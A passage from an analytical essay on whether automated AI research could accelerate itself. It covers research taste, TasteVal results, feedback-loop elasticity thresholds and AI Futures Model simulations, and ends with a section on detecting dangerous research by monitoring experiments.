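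One reader of the announcement doubted that the formula for taste holds far beyond the human range. The formula implies that an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be about 50 times as good at choosing experiments, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Sourbut also commented, repeating his point that taste comes from experience of experiments and goes out of date. If so, m is not a fixed number, and a company short of chips would also be short of the experience that improves its systems' taste.

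METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the part of the AI Futures Model that predicts when companies will automate coding. That part extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. One parameter describes whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and changing it can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so it can't isolate the effect of better taste.

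### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. In the simplest version of their model that includes AI research, progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

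Here a is the effect of past improvements in algorithms on the pace of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capability. The growth rate falls over time if the total is below one and stays steady if it is exactly one.

To quantify this condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three factors. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

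The calculation multiplies three factors. The first is the return to research, set at 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. The second is the effect of algorithms on capability, set at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The third is the increase in research effort from each additional ECI point. The product exceeds 1 only if this increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

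We can check this by following the loop once. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, compounded continuously, 4.5 points double it. With a return to research of 1, twice the effort is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last. If effort more than doubles, the next doubling comes sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 0.09 per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which works out to ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a gain of about twelvefold.

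Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high. Even if it were right, it would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs chips. But the average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, and they think the effect of each point is growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is included. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.07, slightly below the estimate of 0.09. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is too weak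 to sustain itself is therefore less secure than the gap between 0.09 and 0.15 suggests.

Acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they cut that process to zero hours, training still takes 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress may come in spurts that end when the remaining problems are hard to check.

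Their calculation leaves out research taste. In it, more capable AI gets more work out of each unit of computing spent on AI researchers, but doesn't make each experiment more useful. They list taste as a subject for future work.

### Adding TasteVal to the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn used their TasteVal results to replace the AI Futures Model's estimate of how quickly taste improves, and to add taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. They compared each system's compute multiplier with its ECI score and found that the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Kokotajlo's parameters of 16 August 2026 imply that taste doubles only about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with their figure in place of his.

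| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Lifland's median figures illustrate why the change has such a large effect. If taste improved faster by the same proportion, m would rise from 0.248 to 0.43. A 16-fold increase in software efficiency would then make taste 3.3 times as good instead of twice as good. Because ideas would still become only 2.4 times harder to find, progress would speed up instead of slowing down.

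Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that taste improves as quickly in a leading company's research, where much larger experiments run in parallel, as it does in experiments run on one chip. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing the problem, improve at the same rate.

The trend is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's figure of 8. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points, about half as fast as he assumes. If that older rate returned, the same substitution would make a taste-only singularity less likely than it is in his simulations.

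Doubling the compute multiplier may also be worth less than doubling taste. In the AI Futures Model, twice as many chips provide less than twice the throughput, so a researcher who needs half the chips is less than twice as productive. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because a higher multiplier is like having faster chips rather than more of them.

In December 2025, the default settings of Kokotajlo's model implied that AI would reach the taste of a median AI company researcher in about May 2030. Less than a year later, Opus 5.5 did better than the best human experts in TasteVal. Either AI taste is improving much faster than he expected, or TasteVal measures an easier skill than the one in his model, or both. Kirgis and colleagues found failures in open-ended projects, where the agent had no score to guide it, which suggests that the two skills are at least partly different.

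### Adding TasteVal to the feedback loop

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling of the multiplier every 4.6 points means that each point adds

ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151

to the logarithm of effective experiment compute. In other words, one more ECI point is worth about 16% more chips for experiments. This is almost exactly the threshold of 0.154, but it counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. AI researchers contribute in proportion to their own share of spending. Taken together, the loop sustains itself if

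γ × (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments) > 0.154.

γ measures how valuable a more capable AI researcher is compared with more copies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a one-point increase in ECI is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies. The table shows our calculations of how large γ would have to be for several ways of dividing the budget.

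| Experiments | AI researchers | People | γ needed without better taste | γ needed with better taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 0.92 | 0.47 |

Without better taste, a company that spends half its budget on experiments falls just short, even if it employs no people. It no longer falls short with better taste, for most plausible values of γ. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that, in a fully automated company, a γ above about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of the budget.

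The result fails if people still do much of the research. If a third of spending goes to human researchers and more than about 30% goes to experiments, no value of γ in the estimated range is high enough for the loop to sustain itself. Companies' recent spending may have been close to this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and experiments probably took a substantial share. TasteVal's trend therefore implies only that the loop might sustain itself after companies automate nearly all their research, not that it already does.

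Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include better experimental taste. If it does, they count some of the benefit twice. Their estimate of 0.151 also has a wide error range, from about 0.08 to 0.22.

That margin matters most if experiments become the main bottleneck. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments and AI researchers become cheap, nearly all spending will eventually go to experiments. AI labour then hardly affects the condition, and the result depends on whether taste adds more or less than 0.154 per point. The current estimate is too uncertain to determine which.

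### Reports of faster research

Most reports of how much AI speeds up research come from the people using it. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated a productivity gain of about four times. METR asked technical workers a similar question in 2026, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR is independent of the AI companies, but its figures are still the workers' own estimates.

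Self-reported speedups can be badly wrong. When METR measured experienced open-source developers working with early 2025 tools, AI slowed them down, and the developers overestimated how much it helped. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including the fourfold estimate.

AI companies also publish their own measurements. Anthropic says its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't depend on anyone's impression, but lines of code are a poor measure of research, particularly when AI makes them easy to write. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of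 the time in April 2026. This comparison comes closer to measuring taste, and its result agrees with TasteVal's finding that taste is improving, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI progress as a whole has become. If a company did four times as much thinking with the same chips, the substitution formula with equal weights and a p of −0.155 would give only 1.9 times the progress. Coding is only part of the thinking, so faster coding alone would have a smaller effect. In December 2025, Lifland's median parameters implied that AI was speeding up software research by about 10%.

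The pace of the ECI is a more independent check. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that this acceleration came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help, so something else must have caused most of it. TasteVal reports two trends, a doubling every 3.0 months and a doubling every 4.6 ECI points, which together imply a pace of roughly 18 points a year since December 2025. That is a little faster than 15, but the margins of error are too wide to show a real change. So far, the evidence that AI helps researchers is much stronger than the evidence that it has accelerated overall progress.

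Forecasts made without these models were more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance. Both groups made these forecasts before the recent trend in TasteVal began.

### Watching for dangerous research

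If research can't do without experiments, governments might also be able to detect dangerous technology by looking for signs of the experiments needed to develop it. Sourbut gives the example of dangerous nanotechnology, whose developers would need equipment, materials and skilled people. Intelligence and security agencies could work out which experiments such a project would need and then look for unusual purchases of machines, shipments of rare materials, movements of specialists, or known side effects of the tests.

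The same need for experiments slows down defensive work, including the development of new kinds of vaccine and new ways of monitoring for diseases. Sourbut suggests giving AI systems laboratory records and expert interviews from defensive fields first. Defenders would then need fewer experiments, though somebody would have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the records.

The main objection is that simulations leave fewer traces. Sourbut counts a simulation as an experiment, but a group can run one without buying rare materials or building a laboratory. It needs computing power, which millions of customers use for harmless purposes. For equipment with so many uses, Sourbut proposes inspections and audits to check that people run only permitted experiments. Inspectors would have to understand what a computation is for, which is much harder than counting chips.

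Better prediction would also make physical experiments harder to detect. If a predictor cut the number of tests from 200 to 21, as in the earlier example of rare successes, a secret project could buy about a tenth of the materials and finish sooner. An entirely new technology would still need more real tests than a modified version of a well-studied substance, because there would be less existing data to base predictions on. Monitoring experiments is therefore likely to work better against new kinds of danger than against variations on known ones.
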